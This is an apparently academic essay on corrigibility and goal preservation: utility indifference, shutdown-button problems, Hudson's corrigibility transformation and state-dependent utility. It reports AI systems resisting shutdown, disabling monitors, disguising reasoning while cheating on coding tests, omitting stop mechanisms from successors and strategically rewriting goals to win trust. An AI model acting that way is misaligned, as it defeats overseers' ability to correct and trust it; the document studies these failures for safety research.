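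Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, examines the step from claiming that self-preservation is useful to an agent to predicting that the agent will pursue it. Even if staying in existence would help an agent achieve one of its goals, it doesn't follow that the agent will probably try to stay in existence, because its other goals may conflict with doing so. Predicting what the agent will do requires knowing all its goals and how it weighs them. The same is true of goal preservation. If the machine cares about clips and also about doing what its owner asks, keeping u is still useful for making clips, but the machine may accept v when the owner requests it.

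Thorstad also discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen AI models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Staying on would help them finish the task. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a later test by a team at DeepMind, resistance disappeared in three leading models once the instructions explained how to comply. It also disappeared when the team told the models that a more capable system would replace them.

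These results concern shutdown in a single task, so they are only indirect evidence about changes of goal. They do show that behaviour can vary greatly with the instructions, even when staying on is just as useful for the original task.

Even a claim of usefulness needs a standard of comparison. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that convergence arguments need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. Some accounts explain promotion in terms of probability, but these must specify the alternative the action is compared with. For example, adopting v makes a large output of clips more likely than shutting the factory would, but less likely than keeping u would.

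### Desires drawn at random

One way to predict whether an unknown agent will keep its goal is to ask how many possible goals would favour keeping it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to study an agent whose intrinsic desires are chosen at random. Gallow finds that instrumental rationality still biases such an agent towards some kinds of choice, including those that preserve its desires.

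A small example shows how such a bias can arise. Tonight Sia can take a pill that will replace her desires. Tomorrow she will choose between a trip to the mountains and a trip to the sea, and she knows the pill would make her choose the sea. The value to her of each complete outcome, including whether she took the pill, is drawn independently from the same distribution.

If Sia refuses the pill, she can have the better of two outcomes, the mountains or the sea with her old desires. If she takes it, she gets only one, the sea with her new desires. The three outcomes are equally likely to be the one she now values most, so the probability that she prefers to refuse is 2/3. With ten destinations, the probability rises to 10/11, or about 91%. With only one, it is 1/2 and the bias disappears. Sia's reason for keeping her desires is that she will use them to make a later choice, and that choice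 is worth more when she has more options.

Sia still prefers the pill in a third of the draws with two destinations, because the random draw may make her like having new desires. If we exclude that possibility, as Everitt and colleagues do, the sea is worth as much to her with her new desires as with her old ones. She then never prefers the pill, but she is indifferent to it in the half of the draws where she already prefers the sea.

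The bias also depends on how Sia makes plans, because new desires threaten her present ones only if they control what she does later. Gallow distinguishes a *resolute* chooser, who adopts a plan at the start and sticks to it, from a *sophisticated* chooser, who makes each decision when it comes. The Sia who predicts that she will go to the sea is sophisticated. If she were resolute, she could take the pill and still go to the mountains as planned. There would then be four possible outcomes, two with the pill and two without it, each equally likely to be her favourite, so she would prefer the pill half the time.

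Gallow also finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance. Suppose Sia can choose one certain destination or either of two tickets, each giving an even chance of two other destinations. If the destinations' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, she prefers the certain trip about 38% of the time and each ticket about 31%. The average of two random values tends to fall near the middle, so the certain trip's single value is more often the highest of the three. It is also more often the lowest, so the certain trip is no better on average.

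A critic objected that Gallow's models include no actions comparable to acquiring resources or developing technology, so they can't show that random desires don't favour such actions. The critic expected most agents with random desires to seek more control early on and use it later. Gallow was "not at all confident" about what would happen in the case the critic had in mind. This disagreement matters less for desire preservation, because the example there already includes the benefit of controlling a later choice.

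The probability that Sia prefers to refuse the pill also doesn't measure how much she would lose by taking it. Suppose that the value she places on each destination is drawn independently and evenly from between 0 and 1, that she doesn't care about the pill itself, and that her new desires are equally likely to lead her to any destination. With two destinations, she expects 2/3 if she refuses and 1/2 if she takes the pill, a loss of 1/6. With ten, the expected loss is 10/11 − 1/2, or about 0.41. Both losses would change if the values were drawn from a different distribution.

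Such results are also hard to apply to a particular agent. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises an argument by Turner and colleagues about what would happen under most rearrangements of an agent's values, produced by swapping the values of different outcomes. The paper objects that this reveals little about how the agent itself will behave. Similarly, a random draw of desires may be a reasonable model when we know nothing about an agent's values, but real agents get their values from upbringing, design or training. We know u for the clip-and-staple machine, so we can calculate the loss directly.

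## Compensating the agent for the change

With γ at 0.99, the clip-and-staple machine values its future at 10,000 clips if it keeps u and at 9,000 if v replaces u. A supplier could make up the difference by delivering 1,000 clips, or a designer could do so by writing the machine's utility function to add 1,000 points to every future containing the change. Both futures then score 10,000, and the machine has no reason to keep the technician out or to send for him. An agent is *indifferent* to a change of its utility function when it gains nothing by causing or preventing that change.

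*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) developed the idea for a cruder intervention. Someone sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system if it turns against people. A system that foresees this will first take control of the detonator or the person, so the explosives only add a step to its plan. If it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it would skip that step, because a simpler plan is less likely to fail.

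The method in Armstrong's (2015) *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* changes what the system values and leaves its beliefs alone. Armstrong rejects the alternative of making the system believe that nobody will ever press the button, partly because "the button would never be pushed" is hard to define in basic terms, and partly because giving false beliefs to a very capable system could have unpredictable effects.

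### Cancelling the loss

The construction needs a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, that settles whether the intervention goes ahead. Suppose the technician's signal to install v has to pass through a random switch. If the switch lets it through, v replaces u. If the switch blocks it, the machine keeps u. The machine then calculates as follows:

1. It groups its possible futures by their history up to the switch, so that the futures in a group differ only in what happens from then on.
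2. Within each group, it works out the expected u of the futures in which the signal gets through. In the example this is 9,000.
3. It works out the expected u of the futures in which the switch blocks the signal, here 10,000.
4. It leaves the scores of the blocked futures as they are. From the score of every other future it subtracts the first figure, and then it adds the second.

For a future in which the signal gets through, this gives

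corrected score = u − E[u, if the signal gets through] + E[u, if the switch blocks it] = u − 9,000 + 10,000.

The average of u over these futures is 9,000, so their average corrected score is 10,000, the same as for the blocked futures. Armstrong proves that the probability of each result doesn't affect the agent's decisions before the event. The designers can therefore make it almost certain that the signal gets through.

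The constant of 1,000 applies only to one set of circumstances. If the owner doubles both the supply of wire and the limit on staples, the two futures are worth 20,000 and 18,000, and the constant becomes 2,000. The designers don't have to foresee this or even understand u, because the machine calculates the averages itself. Armstrong warns that giving the machine this task could be dangerous, because it will be improving itself and its view of the world at the same time. He also prefers a truly random event to one that is merely unknown. If the machine discovered in advance that the switch couldn't block the signal, it would have to average over impossible futures, which means dividing zero by zero.

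### Taking on the new function

No agent is left after an explosion, but after a change of values there is one, and it needs a utility function under which it behaves as v prescribes. In the 2015 version, the machine's function after the change is

v − E[v, if the change happens] + E[u, if the switch blocks the signal].

Under v the machine expects 140 points a day, or 14,000 in all, so its new function is v − 14,000 + 10,000. It expects 10,000 points from this function, the same as it expected before the change. The two constants don't affect its choices, so it makes ten staples a day like any machine with v.

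The scale of v makes no difference because the formula subtracts v's expected value. If the designers double every number in v, the machine adds 28,000 and subtracts 28,000. Under later-value evaluation, doubling v makes the change more attractive. Armstrong also shows that an agent is indifferent between two replacement functions if choosing between them neither raises nor lowers its utility according to u, so it has no reason to look for one that is easy to score highly on. The utility functions must be bounded, or the agent must at least be unable to produce unlimited utility.

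Armstrong proved that such an agent maximises only u until the change and only v afterwards, so it doesn't prepare for the change. Suppose the machine can overhaul its clip press today, for a gain of 50 clips, or next week, for a gain of 60. The signal will arrive tomorrow, and a machine with v would spend the time on staples instead. Without compensation, a machine that judged by u would do the overhaul today. The compensated machine puts it off, because its compensation depends on what it would have achieved if the switch had blocked the signal, and in that case it would have gained 60 clips by waiting. It then switches to v and never does the overhaul. For the same reason, it wouldn't give up a single clip to arrange for somebody to restore u later.

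The machine would also accept bad bets. Suppose it can trade 50 clips for a ticket that returns 100 if the switch blocks the signal, which happens one time in a billion. The machine makes the trade because the ticket always wins in the futures used to set its compensation. Armstrong accepts that the agent will sacrifice anything it may value in the future for a tiny gain now. He says indifference requires this, though it may still be undesirable.

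The agent is indifferent only to changes that its program tells it to accept. If a thief breaks in to install v without using the signal, the machine still stands to lose 1,000 clips, so it has a reason to stop him. Armstrong intends this, since he wants the agent to resist illegitimate changes.

### When the constant is wrong

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, including Armstrong (2015), examine this kind of compensation using an agent with a shutdown button. They treat shutdown as a crude form of correction that is simple enough to analyse exactly. They look for a utility function that meets five conditions. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button. It should have no incentive to prevent the press and none to cause it. It should build other agents only if they obey the button too. Otherwise, it should pursue its normal goal. Nayebi (2026) still uses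 these conditions to define corrigibility, the property Goldstein wanted his AI to have.

Suppose the designers of the clip machine fix a constant c in advance. A future with the change then scores 9,000 + c, compared with 10,000 without it, so an act that lowers the probability of the change by δ is worth δ × (1,000 − c) to the machine. If c is 800, the machine will give up as many as 100 clips to reduce the probability from 80% to 30%. If c is 1,300, it will give up as many as 150 clips to raise the probability from 30% to 80%. Soares and colleagues prove the corresponding results for the button. The agent will accept a given loss to make a press less likely if the constant is low enough, and to make a press more likely if the constant is high enough. They consider the second error potentially very dangerous, because an agent that can't reach its own button might deliberately do harm so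 that its programmers press it.

A simulation in Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020) shows how exact the balance has to be. An agent runs a car factory for 25 steps and can build ten cars at each step. A petrol car earns it 2 points until the public presses a button to end petrol production, and −2 after that. An electric car always earns 1 point. By default, the public presses the button at the end of step 6, but the agent can build one fewer car in a step to lobby for an earlier or later press.

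If each round of lobbying moves the press by 0.6 of a step, the agent gains by delaying it. The agent loses one petrol car, worth 2 points, but gains 6 points on average, because ten cars a step earn 2 points each instead of 1 during the delay. Holtman then varied the reward for an electric car built after the press. At 1.5 points the agent still lobbied for delay, at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press, and at exactly 2 it didn't lobby.

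A constant that is correct at first may become wrong later. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent may start out indifferent to shutdown, then win a lottery and have more to lose from being shut down. Holtman adds that if people choose the balancing reward only when they press the button, the agent can also lobby them about that choice.

### Successors and bad news

Soares and colleagues therefore let the correction depend on what the agent does. Their designers supply one utility function for normal operation and another that rewards a proper shutdown. For each act, the agent adds to the shutdown score

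E[normal utility, if nobody presses the button] − E[shutdown utility, if somebody does].

The sum makes a press and no press equally good whichever act the agent chooses. The agent shuts down on command, and it won't give up anything merely to change the chance of a press. But each act is now worth what it would be worth if nobody pressed the button, so the agent plans as though a press were impossible.

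An agent compensated in this way has no reason to maintain its stop button. Suppose the clip machine, which now has a stop button, is about to build a second machine to take over its work. Giving the second machine a receiver for the stop signal would use the wire for one clip. Without the receiver, the first machine's normal future is worth 10,000 points. If somebody presses the button, the shutdown function gives 9,000 points when everything stops but only 500 when the second machine keeps running. The correction rises from 1,000 to 9,500 to offset the bad shutdown, so the total is still 10,000. With the receiver, the total is 9,999 whether or not anybody presses the button. The machine therefore leaves the receiver out, however little wire it would use and however bad the failed shutdown would be.

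Soares and colleagues write that Armstrong's own version avoids this failure. Armstrong is less sure, because an indifferent agent might not preserve the mechanism for updating its values, or might create agents that lack one. He suggests that a small adjustment may solve this problem. He also says that an indifferent system may take the off button apart if it needs the materials.

The second failure is that the correction can give an agent a reason to arrange its own shutdown after bad outcomes. Suppose an agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10. The correction credits the agent with the same 10 when the arm shuts it down,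 so the agent expects 10 either way and builds the arm. Soares and colleagues compare this to what the philosopher David Lewis called an irrational policy of "managing the news". In a richer setting, an agent might take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down in all but the best outcomes.

The mistake comes from comparing a shutdown after tails with a future in which the coin landed heads. Armstrong's 2010 construction compares futures with the same history up to the random switch. It therefore compares a shutdown after tails with a blocked shutdown after tails, which is worth nothing, and the agent gains nothing from the arm. Soares and colleagues also expect that some form of counterfactual reasoning could fix the problem. They think the trouble with successors is harder to remove, because it comes from the balancing itself.

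### Holtman's safety layer

Holtman claims to have removed it with a safety layer that transforms the utility function of any agent that maximises expected utility. Like Armstrong's approach, the layer has the agent compute the balance itself when somebody presses the button, so nobody needs to find the right reward in advance. According to Holtman, agents with the layer meet all five conditions and a sixth, and they have an incentive to protect the layer's key elements. The indifferent machine lacked this incentive when it left out the receiver.

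The proof holds for what Holtman calls a large set of "non-hostile universes". In a hostile universe, something may be strong enough to break the safety features, and Holtman leaves open how an agent should behave after a successful attack. The model lets an agent's reward function change but not its discount factor. In the simulations, the agent predicts perfectly because it can run a copy of the program that simulates its world. These conditions favour an agent that must calculate its own compensation.

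Meeting the conditions may not be enough either. Holtman reports that a companion paper describes an agent that provably satisfies all of them but is still less corrigible than one would like.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) replaces the balancing constant with a prediction. The method first gives every action two versions, one that refuses changes and one that accepts them. Because the agent can refuse any change without penalty, it has no reason to put resources into barricades or lobbying.

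The agent then predicts how well each action would serve its original goal if it refused any change and went on pursuing that goal. Its new goal is to choose the action with the highest reward, where

reward = predicted value of the action if the agent refuses changes + a small bonus if it accepts them.

The first term is the same whether the agent accepts or refuses, so the choice between the two versions depends only on the bonus. The new goal also has a discount factor of zero, so the agent takes the future into account only through the prediction and has no reason to protect its goal for the sake of later rewards.

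Suppose the technician is certain to come, and a barricade costing 60 clips is certain to keep him out. With a bonus of 1, the machine's four options compare as follows:

| Action | Value by u | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Work as usual, refuse the change | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Work as usual, accept the change | 9,000 | 10,001 |
| Build the barricade, refuse | 9,940 | 9,940 |
| Build the barricade, accept | 9,940 | 9,941 |

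The machine works as usual and lets the technician in. A bonus of 500 would lead to the same choice, whereas an error of a few hundred points in Armstrong's constant would be harmful. This is because the machine earns the bonus by choosing to accept, whether or not anyone sends a change, so it has no reason to attract one. It also gains nothing from the arm and the coin. If it refuses the shutdown, the arm does not improve its chance of heads, and the predicted value stays at 5.

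Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the best actions would always stay the same were the goal guaranteed to survive changes sent through designated channels. The main theorem is that the transformation turns any goal into a corrigible one, provided the original doesn't itself value the agent's having a particular goal. Until the first request for a change arrives, the agent does as well by the original goal as an agent that still had it, assuming that the world responds to what the agent does and not to which goal it has. A similar assumption kept the loss L from being negative. Hudson also proves that no other corrigible goal does better by the original goal if changes sent through designated channels don't take effect. Two further results show that the agent lets people interrupt an action midway and has no incentive to tamper with its own goal.

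To deal with successors, Hudson adds a penalty for creating agents that don't accept changes, and makes it larger than anything the agent could gain by creating them. The clip machine would then fit the receiver. But the proof assumes a known list of the actions that create such agents, and Hudson doesn't offer a general definition of them. The main result also leaves the agent indifferent between an action that happens to block changes without reducing its reward and one that doesn't block them, so designers have to make sure that interfering with the channel always reduces the agent's reward at least slightly.

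Hudson tested the method by training agents in small grid worlds. In the first, an agent had to cross two tiles to reach its target, and each tile had a 90% chance of triggering a shutdown request. Only one tile's request came through the designated channel, which the agent was supposed to respect. The agent could refuse the designated request or push buttons that disabled the tiles. With both tiles active, agents trained with the transformation accepted the designated shutdown in 89% of 64 training runs, close to the maximum possible with a 90% chance of a request. Agents trained in the standard way accepted it in 6% of runs, and agents given a large reward for shutting down accepted it in 9%. Agents that couldn't refuse the request never accepted it in this setting, and in 62.5% of runs they pushed the button that disabled it.

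In the second experiment, agents collected fruit, and picking certain unripe fruit usually triggered a request to replace their policy with one that picked only ripe fruit. Transformed agents accepted the change 95% to 98% of the time, depending on how much fruit there was, compared with about 5% for standard agents. A large reward for accepting worked almost as well when fruit was plentiful. But agents trained that way often passed over ripe fruit beside them to look for fruit that would get them changed, which is the error caused by setting the constant too high.

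Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing it in a prompt. The models were given coding tests they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor could shut them down if it caught them. On average, they disabled the monitor in 73% of cases when their goal was just to pass without getting caught, and in 1% when the prompt described the transformed goal. That prompt told them to act as though they would disable the monitor but not to do it, so the drop may be largely due to their following that instruction. Among cases where the models cheated, the share in which they tried to disguise their reasoning also fell, from about 17% to 0.1%, even though the prompt didn't mention disguise.

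### Whether the change is then worth nothing

The compensation adds points to the machine's score but produces no clips. After the change, the factory makes 90 clips a day however the machine scores them, and an owner who shares u is 1,000 clips worse off. Armstrong's constant comes from this loss, so a designer who uses it accepts that the change is worth −1,000 by u. The supplier's crate is different because u counts the clips in it, so the machine follows its own values when it accepts the crate. If it accepts the technician's change because of a constant, it is following values that somebody else adjusted.

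A machine that had only u wouldn't make this adjustment itself. Building a barricade would lose it 60 clips but give it a 50% chance of stopping the technician, which is worth a net 440 clips to it. If the machine installed the compensation first, it would no longer build the barricade, so by u it would lose those 440 clips. The designers therefore have to put the compensation in place before the machine can object, and then depend on the machine to keep it there. Armstrong thinks an agent with a corrected utility function will normally replace it only with another corrected one, but he admits that this isn't automatically true.

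If a utility function simply describes what an agent prefers, the compensated machine really is indifferent, because its function is now the corrected one and assigns the change a value of zero. But that value results from how somebody built the machine. It gives no guidance to Gandhi, who has no compensating constant in his preferences and is asking what the pill is worth by his current values. Pettigrew's weighting at least gives an agent a reason to accept the change, namely that its later self will value the result, whereas Armstrong's formula subtracts whatever the later self expects to gain.

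Designers may also not want the machine to be indifferent to the change. Suppose the owner has made a mistake in writing v, and the machine could point it out by giving up one clip. A machine that judged by u would do so to save 1,000 clips, but it would be just as willing to deceive the owner if that worked better. An indifferent machine would neither warn the owner nor deceive them. Penalising only deception might preserve the warning, but Soares and colleagues expect an agent with such a penalty to search for ways of influencing people that the definition of deception doesn't cover. They would rather remove the incentive to influence people altogether, which also removes the incentive to warn.

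How much an agent should give up to keep the button working is a separate choice. Soares and colleagues ask how much time and effort it should spend on this but don't settle on an answer. None is too little, as the missing receiver shows, but an agent that put preserving the button above everything else might use up its resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. Hudson's penalty is larger than any possible gain, but it applies only to the listed actions.

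Somebody also has to decide whose changes the agent should accept. Hudson warns that a corrigible agent lets whoever controls the designated channel replace a goal that benefits society with one that serves a few private interests. He suggests regulation or oversight bodies as safeguards. The compensated agent can't guard against this itself, because it assigns the same value to every change that arrives through the channel.

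## Does a change of values act like a change of beliefs?

With Soares and colleagues' correction, an agent plans as though nobody will press its button, although it knows that somebody may. Its designers changed its utility function, not its beliefs, yet it behaves as if it had a false belief. If every change of values worked this way, one could think of the machine with v as a machine that still has u but is wrong about some fact. That would affect how an agent should evaluate the change, because people who are wrong about facts often find out.

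A "shift in outcome probabilities" can mean two things here. When v replaces u, the machine acts differently, so large outputs of clips become less likely. But an agent may also choose *as if* it thought some outcomes had become more likely, whether or not they have. Only this second kind of shift makes a change of values resemble a change of beliefs.

### Trading utility for probability

An agent that maximises expected utility considers only the product of each outcome's probability and utility. Suppose the agent can choose between a ticket that pays 1 point if a fair coin lands heads and one that pays 2 points if it lands tails. The agent takes the tails ticket. We can make it switch by tripling the utility of everything that happens if the coin lands heads, or by raising its probability of heads from 1/2 to 3/4.

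| | Heads ticket | Tails ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 | 1/2 × 2 = 1 |
| Utilities on heads tripled | 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 | 1/2 × 2 = 1 |
| Probability of heads raised to 3/4 | 3/4 × 1 = 0.75 | 1/4 × 2 = 0.5 |

Each score in the second row is double the one in the third. Doubling every score doesn't alter a choice, so the two changes would also lead to the same choice between any other tickets.

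Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general rule. Let p(s) be the agent's probability for a state of the world s, and q(s) some other probability that we want to attribute to it. We then set

new utility in state s = (p(s) / q(s)) × old utility.

Multiplying the new utility by q(s) gives p(s) × old utility, so every act keeps its expected utility. This works for any q that gives each state a nonzero probability.

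In one of Baccelli's examples, a man thinks rain is as likely as not and counts his wealth in dollars. A euro will be worth one dollar if it rains and two if it doesn't. If he bets in dollars, he is indifferent between a prize for rain and the same prize for dry weather. If he bets in euros, he prefers the prize for dry weather. An observer who treats a euro as equally valuable in both cases will then conclude that he puts the chance of rain at one third.

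### The surgeon's bets

A utility function is *state-dependent* if the same prize is worth more in some states of the world than in others. This makes it harder to infer an agent's beliefs from its choices. The statistician Leonard Savage had found conditions under which an agent's choices among bets fit a single utility function and, apparently, a single set of probabilities. The economist Robert Aumann wrote to him about the problem in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (published in 1987).

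Aumann put a case to Savage in which a Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) makes Smith a surgeon whose opinion of her chances is worth having, and supposes that someone tries to learn his opinion by letting him bet on the result.

Suppose Smith thinks his wife is as likely to live as to die, but he would enjoy money half as much if she died. A prize he gets if she lives is then worth twice as much to him as the same prize if she dies, so he bets as though her probability of living were 2/3. If nothing would matter to him after her death, he won't pay anything for a bet that she will die, just as if he were certain that she will live.

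Some reactions do show up in Smith's bets. Suppose he would become cautious as a widower, so that money would be worth only its square root to him. One ticket pays if the operation fails, which has a probability of 1/2. Another pays on an event that has a probability of 1/10 and can happen only if the operation succeeds. With a prize of 9, the failure ticket is worth 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 to him and the other is worth 1/10 × 9 = 0.9. With a prize of 100, they are worth 5 and 10. He seems to change his mind about which event is likelier when only the prize has changed, which violates one of Savage's conditions. But if widowhood would instead halve his enjoyment or end it, his bets satisfy all the conditions. According to Baccelli, we can safely conclude only one thing from such choices, which is that if an agent cares what it receives in some event, it gives that event a probability above zero.

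One way around the problem is to ask about imaginary situations. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) adds the requirement that a person's actual preferences be consistent with those he would have under a hypothetical set of probabilities. For example, Smith might say how he would bet if he knew the chances were even. If he would still want twice as large a prize for failure as for success, the difference must come from his utilities, and an observer can allow for it when interpreting his real bets. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) objects that the method relies on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical probabilities, so it doesn't guarantee a unique answer. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) instead adds a second ranking, of lotteries over combinations of a state and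 a prize, so it too needs more than Smith's choices among bets.

Smith's choices could reveal more if he could influence the operation. The rule for converting p into q uses one ratio for each state. If the probabilities depend on what Smith does, that ratio will usually differ from act to act, and no single set of state-dependent utilities will fit all his choices. Baccelli (2019) shows that an agent's choices can reveal its beliefs if its influence over the state is varied enough and the utility of a prize in a given state doesn't also depend on the act. He adds that some agents who don't maximise expected utility reveal their beliefs even without such influence. The problem remains for an expected-utility maximiser that can't affect the state.

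### Changing utilities on purpose

Armstrong's *Utility vs Probability* uses the equivalence as a design tool. A designer who wants an AI system to behave as though the odds of some event X were twice what it believes can double the utility of everything that happens if X occurs. This avoids giving the system a false belief, which might not last. Multiplying by zero would make the system ignore X altogether, which is how Armstrong's earlier indifference method works.

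Doubling a system's scores for outcomes where X happens is safe only if the system can't affect X. Otherwise, the doubling can make it pursue or prevent X, depending on an arbitrary choice of zero point. Suppose the system expects 10 points if X happens and 12 if it doesn't. Doubling the score for X changes these to 20 and 12, so the system now tries to make X happen. Subtracting 20 from every score at the start would not have changed the original system's behavior, but the two scores would have been −10 and −8. Doubling the score for X would then give −20 and −8, and the system would try to prevent X.

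Armstrong's remedy is a constant that makes both cases equally good, like the one that compensates the machine for v. A single constant may not be enough. For example, if X is the result of a coin toss and somebody the system dislikes bets on it, the system will start to care how the coin lands. The indifference method therefore balances the two cases separately for each history leading up to X.

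A commenter challenged Armstrong to name a situation where changing the utilities and changing the belief would produce different behaviour. If there was none, the commenter argued, one method couldn't be dangerous and the other safe. Armstrong replied that a system which thinks "I am in an impossible world" seems more dangerous than one which thinks it can't improve its world. When asked for an actual case, Armstrong worried that changing one probability means adjusting many related ones to keep them consistent, but accepted that changing the system's initial probabilities might be equivalent to changing its utilities. The commenter answered that the ordinary way of raising the probability of X, which multiplies the probability of every world containing X by the same factor, is equivalent to Armstrong's procedure. The commenter seems to be right on the narrow question of what an ideal agent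 will choose.

Conversions go wrong when they are incomplete. *Why can’t we use wrong probabilities in real life?* describes a founder who would feel better believing in a 90% chance of making $1 billion than in the true 10% chance of making $9 billion. Both give an expected profit of $900 million. Then evidence arrives that is twice as likely if the startup will work. The true probability rises to about 18%, and the expected profit rises to $1.64 billion. The founder's 90% rises only to about 95%, but it would have to rise to an impossible 164% to give the same expected profit.

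The founder changed only the value of success. A full conversion would also multiply everything that happens in the world where the startup fails by nine, and divide everything in the world where it succeeds by nine, including the money from any alternative. Suppose the founder could sell the idea for $1.2 billion. The scores, in billions, are then as follows:

| | Before the evidence: start / sell | After the evidence: start / sell |
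|---|---|---|
| True figures | 0.90 / 1.20 | 1.64 / 1.20 |
| Only success rescaled | 0.90 / 1.20 | 0.95 / 1.20 |
| Everything rescaled | 0.90 / 1.20 | 0.95 / 0.69 |

When everything is rescaled, the founder makes the right choice both times. The equivalence therefore still holds after new evidence arrives, but only if the change in utility applies to every outcome in a state.

### When no false belief will do

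Another commenter on *Utility vs Probability* worried that people might use the equivalence to describe an agent with different values as one with false beliefs, and then demand that it correct its errors. Armstrong replied that the translation isn't easy, since it is hard to turn an agent that maximises a complicated u into one that minimises it without redefining the whole universe.

A more formal reply to *Utility vs Probability* explains why. Consider an agent that doesn't know which of several possible worlds it is in and has to choose between act A and act B. For each world, it calculates

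probability of the world × (expected utility of A there − expected utility of B there).

To choose between A and B, an agent can take each possible world and multiply its probability by how much more utility A gives than B there. The agent chooses A if the sum of these numbers is positive. A change of belief can alter the size of any of the numbers, but only a change of utility can turn a positive number into a negative one. So if u favours A in some world and v favours B there, no change of belief has the same effect as replacing u with v, unless the agent gives that world a probability of zero.

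The clip-and-staple machine is an example of this. A day with 100 clips scores 10 points more than a day with 90 clips and 10 staples under u, but 40 points less under v. If the wire works the same way in every world the machine considers possible, no belief about which world it is in would make a machine with u produce staples.

To act like a machine with v, a machine with u would need a stranger belief, such as that every staple it makes causes five clips to appear in a distant warehouse. It would then make ten staples a day and score the day at 90 + 50 = 140, as v does. Somebody could correct this belief by taking the machine to the warehouse. But if the clips are supposed to appear where nobody can ever look, no observation will count against the belief, and the machine will go on making staples as it would with v. The formal reply mentions a workaround of this sort, using worlds that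 no observation can tell apart, but leaves the details open.

### A thousand tosses

A repeated game shows how much the difference matters over time. The game and its figures are an illustration, not taken from the sources above. The figures follow from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, which the formal reply also uses.

A bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin. Heads-heavy coins land heads 60% of the time, and tails-heavy coins land heads 40% of the time. A player draws one coin, calls heads or tails before each toss, and wins a prize for each correct call. The player sees every toss, and its utility function u gives each prize 1 point. If the coin is tails-heavy, calling tails wins 0.6 prizes per toss on average and calling heads wins 0.4, so each call of heads wins 0.2 fewer prizes on average than a call of tails would.

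Suppose somebody persuades the player that nine coins in ten are heads-heavy. By Bayes' rule, each tails multiplies the odds of a heads-heavy coin by 2/3, and each heads multiplies them by 3/2. The player starts at 9 to 1 and calls tails whenever tails are ahead by six or more. With a tails-heavy coin, it calls heads 40 times on average, however long the game lasts, and so loses 8 prizes. A player that started with even odds would lose 2.5 while it was learning. Even a player that thought only one coin in a million was tails-heavy would lose no more than 37 on average. The total loss from the false belief is therefore finite, even without discounting.

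Now suppose that the player's beliefs are correct, but somebody has tripled the value it places on prizes won with heads. After a few hundred tosses, the player is almost certain that the coin favors tails. It still calls heads, because 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 is more than 0.6. Judged by u, it loses 0.2 prizes a toss, or 200 over a thousand tosses, and the loss keeps growing. The player is still learning, and it would call tails if it thought the chance of heads was below 1/4. But whatever odds it arrives at, it acts as though the odds of heads were three times as high, and more tosses won't correct this because no toss is evidence that a prize for heads is worth only 1 point.

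For a single toss, tripling the value of heads has the same effect as a false belief. Over many tosses the effects differ, because each toss gives evidence about the coin that can correct the false belief, while the extra value applies to the result of every toss. But a change of values can also be about the coin. Suppose a player has correct beliefs but gives nine times as much weight to everything that happens if the coin is heads-heavy. It will make the same choice on every toss as the player who was misled about the bag, and it will lose the same 8 prizes. Once it is nearly sure that the coin is tails-heavy, the extra weight on the heads-heavy case hardly affects its choices, even though its utility function never changes back.

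Some false beliefs, however, last as long as a preference. If the player starts out certain that its coin is heads-heavy, it gives a tails-heavy coin zero probability, and no evidence can raise that probability under Bayes' rule. The player then calls heads forever. The same thing can happen if it stops receiving evidence, for instance because it sees a toss only when it calls tails and never thinks tails worth calling. A false belief can also do damage that remains after the belief is corrected. A clip machine that scraps its press because it wrongly thinks the press is broken may learn the truth the next day, but it will no longer have the press.

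Suppose the player learns, before drawing a coin, that somebody will tamper with its mind tonight. By its present beliefs and values, the false belief would lose it only about 1.6 prizes over a thousand tosses, because half the time the coin will be heads-heavy and the error will help. The new taste for heads would lose it about 97 prizes. The player could protect itself against the false belief by leaving a note that the bag holds equal numbers of each kind of coin, if it would trust the note tomorrow. The note wouldn't protect it against the new taste, because it would believe the note and still call heads.

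## When present values favour their own replacement

The player's new taste for heads was a pure loss as judged by u, because nobody gave the player anything for having it. Suppose instead that a wire dealer rewards the change. She offers the clip-and-staple machine 15 extra units of wire a day for as long as it runs, but she deals only with machines that have v. If the machine accepts, it makes 105 clips a day instead of 100, along with its ten staples.

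With γ at 0.99, acting on v lowers the machine's discounted total by 1,000 clips, and the dealer's wire raises it by 1,500. Replacing u therefore scores higher under u than keeping it, although u gives no value to staples and no weight to the machine's later wishes. A more patient machine would make the same choice, because the gain lasts as long as the loss. The long-run average also rises, by 5 clips a day.

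The dealer has to stay in business, though. If there is a 1% chance each day that she closes, and the machine keeps v after she does, her wire is worth only about 754 clips and the machine should refuse. It breaks even if the daily chance is about 0.5%.

Neither the rule that the loss L can't be negative nor the theorem of Everitt and colleagues applies here, because the dealer responds to the machine's values as well as its actions.

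### Changing goals to win trust

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that agents would often meet people like the dealer. Their first example is an AI system that cares only about the number of paperclips. Its programmers are afraid of it and may switch it off. It could promise to look after their welfare, but it would break the promise once it no longer feared them, and they would probably realise this. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' desires, because it expects this to lead to more paperclips.

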